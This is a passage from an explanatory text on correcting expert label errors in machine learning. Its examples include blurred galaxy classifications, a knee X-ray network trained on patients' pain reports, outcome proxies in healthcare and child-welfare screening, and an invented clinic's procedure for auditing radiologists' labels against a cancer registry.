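| 5 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 2.07 |

After training, the network needs only the image, so it can classify galaxies whose blur nobody has measured.

To fit the formula, the team assumed that the true share of smooth galaxies is the same at every level of sharpness. If 40% are really smooth, the formula predicts that volunteers will call about 80% smooth when the radius is ten times the blur. Fitting adjusts the formula until its predictions match the volunteers' labels.

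That assumption could be wrong. Distant galaxies tend to look more blurred, and a survey detects only the brighter ones, which are more often smooth. The correction would then treat a real difference between near and distant galaxies as a labelling error. The bias score that improved after the correction depends on a similar assumption, so independent checks are important.

Besides the 11 Hubble images, the team checked how each galaxy's light fades from its centre. About 40% of the galaxies that volunteers had called smooth had light profiles more typical of disks. The galaxies that the corrected network classified as smooth matched the expected profiles better than those labelled smooth after an earlier correction to the volunteers' vote shares. This supports the network's correction, though some disks have profiles like those of smooth galaxies.

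Researchers can make this kind of correction when they can measure the cause of the error for every object and know which way it biases the labels. They also need some trustworthy labels or a sound assumption about the true mix of classes. For radio galaxies, astronomers know each source's apparent size and the telescope's resolution, and they know that blurred sources tend to be labeled FRII. But the true share of FRIs probably varies with distance and luminosity, so astronomers can't safely assume it is constant.

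They could instead estimate the error rate by obtaining new, sharper and more sensitive images of a random sample of small sources. The added sensitivity is needed because a sharp image can miss the faint, spread-out tails that identify an FRI.

### Training on outcomes

In medicine, researchers can sometimes replace the expert's label with the patient's outcome or the patient's own report. One team did this for knee arthritis. Radiologists grade its severity on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and doctors have often attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

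The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower numbers mean more pain. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for development and 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients for testing, where an observation is one knee at one visit. Pain was the main target, but they also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, so it learned partly from the experts.

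The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The next table shows the average gap in pain between groups of patients before and after adjusting for each measure of severity.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
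| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems related to something visible in the X-ray that the grade leaves out. The range of patients in the training data mattered too. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

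When the researchers divided the network's scores into five levels of the same sizes as the radiologists' grades, the two matched only 49% of the time. Judged by decision agreement, the network would have looked like a poor classifier. But the patients' reports of pain show that the disagreements contained useful information. The radiologists may still have applied their scale correctly, because it measures visible damage and was not designed to predict pain.

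The difference could affect treatment. In a simulation, patients were considered for knee replacement if they had both severe pain and severe arthritis. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified based on the radiologists' grade and 22% based on the network's score. The study did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

### When outcomes mislead

A network can also predict an outcome from image patterns that merely correlate with it. Dartmouth Health describes an experiment in which networks used knee X-rays from the same national arthritis project to predict whether patients avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (AUC 0.73). Knees contain no direct evidence of either habit, so the networks must have used such patterns.

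The pain researchers had tested for some of these problems. Their network still predicted pain after they adjusted for body weight, age, recruitment site and several other factors, though the relationship was somewhat weaker. They also trained it on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average it accounted for 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% for the original network on the same sites and 10% for the grade. These checks make a simple shortcut unlikely to explain the whole result, but the researchers could not determine which feature of the knee the network used.

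The outcome may also be a poor measure of what experts are trying to judge. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses a program that used the cost of patients' care to represent their medical needs. In the United States, less is often spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with similar needs, so a network that predicts costs accurately can give priority to white patients over sicker Black patients.

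The main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and existing software helps them by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. But a child can be in danger and need help other than removal. Outcomes are also known only for the reports that workers choose to investigate. If workers consistently dismiss a certain kind of report, the data contain no outcomes for checking whether they were right.

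De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they are consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. Each report has usually had only one reader, so they can't measure agreement directly. They estimate it in three steps:

1. They train a model to predict the call workers' decisions.
2. For each confident prediction, they estimate how much it depends on each worker's past decisions.
3. If it depends on many workers, they treat the experts as consistent and use the predicted decision as the label. Otherwise, they use the recorded outcome.

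For example, the model might be 97% sure that a call worker would investigate a certain report. If that confidence comes from the decisions of twenty workers, the label becomes "investigate", even if the child stayed at home. If it comes almost entirely from one worker, the label is the child's actual outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found reports that workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals did not. Their combined method was significantly more precise on these cases. It assumes that consistent experts are correct, which they acknowledge they can't verify from the data. They suggest checking whether the inferred decisions differ between demographic groups, which would be a warning sign of shared prejudice. The method would fail on blurred radio galaxies, because astronomers consistently choose FRII by default and it would treat that default as reliable knowledge.

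### A procedure for an invented clinic

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 chest X-rays, each labelled "suspicious" or "clear" by one radiologist, and can pay a panel to re-read 600 of them. It can also use a regional registry that records every cancer diagnosis, including those in patients whose X-rays were labelled clear.

The clinic divides the X-rays into ten batches, keeping each patient's images together, and trains ten networks, each leaving out a different batch. Each network then classifies the batch it left out, so it has not learned from those labels. Suppose the network and the radiologist persistently disagree on 400 X-rays. The panel re-reads all 400, and 200 chosen at random from the 9,600 on which the network and radiologist agree. Panel members don't know the earlier answers, and they discuss any case on which they differ.

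The 200 agreed cases are worth the panel's time because only they can reveal errors that the network has copied. If 10 of the 200 labels are wrong, that suggests about 480 wrong labels among the 9,600, with a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 860. That could be more than the number of wrong labels among the 400 disagreements. If most of the ten came from one portable X-ray machine, the clinic should re-read more images from that machine. The estimate of 480 is probably too low, because the panel may miss the same things the original radiologists missed.

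The clinic then compares all 10,000 X-rays with the registry. Using only biopsies would be a mistake, because doctors order them mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. For the 400 disagreements, the registry might show the following.

| Network | Radiologist | Patients | Cancer within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Clear | 150 | 30 |
| Clear | Suspicious | 250 | 20 |

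The network raised 120 false alarms in these cases and the radiologists raised 230, a difference far too large to be chance. The network also caught 30 cancers that the radiologists missed, while the radiologists caught 20 that the network missed. That evidence is much weaker, since 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The clinic could conclude that the network raises fewer false alarms, but it should collect more cases before concluding that the network is better at finding cancer. The registry is also imperfect, since it will miss slow-growing tumours and patients who have moved away, and will include some cancers not yet visible on the X-ray.

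The clinic should count a disagreement with the radiologists in the network's favour only if the network's advantage also appears in patients from another hospital and masking parts of the image doesn't reveal a shortcut. It should also check each important group of patients separately, because performance can improve overall while getting worse for a smaller group.

An observatory could follow the same procedure, using deeper and sharper images of a random sample of galaxies in place of the cancer registry. If the network and the astronomers disagreed about a galaxy without such an image, that would be a reason to look at the galaxy again, but not evidence that either is right.
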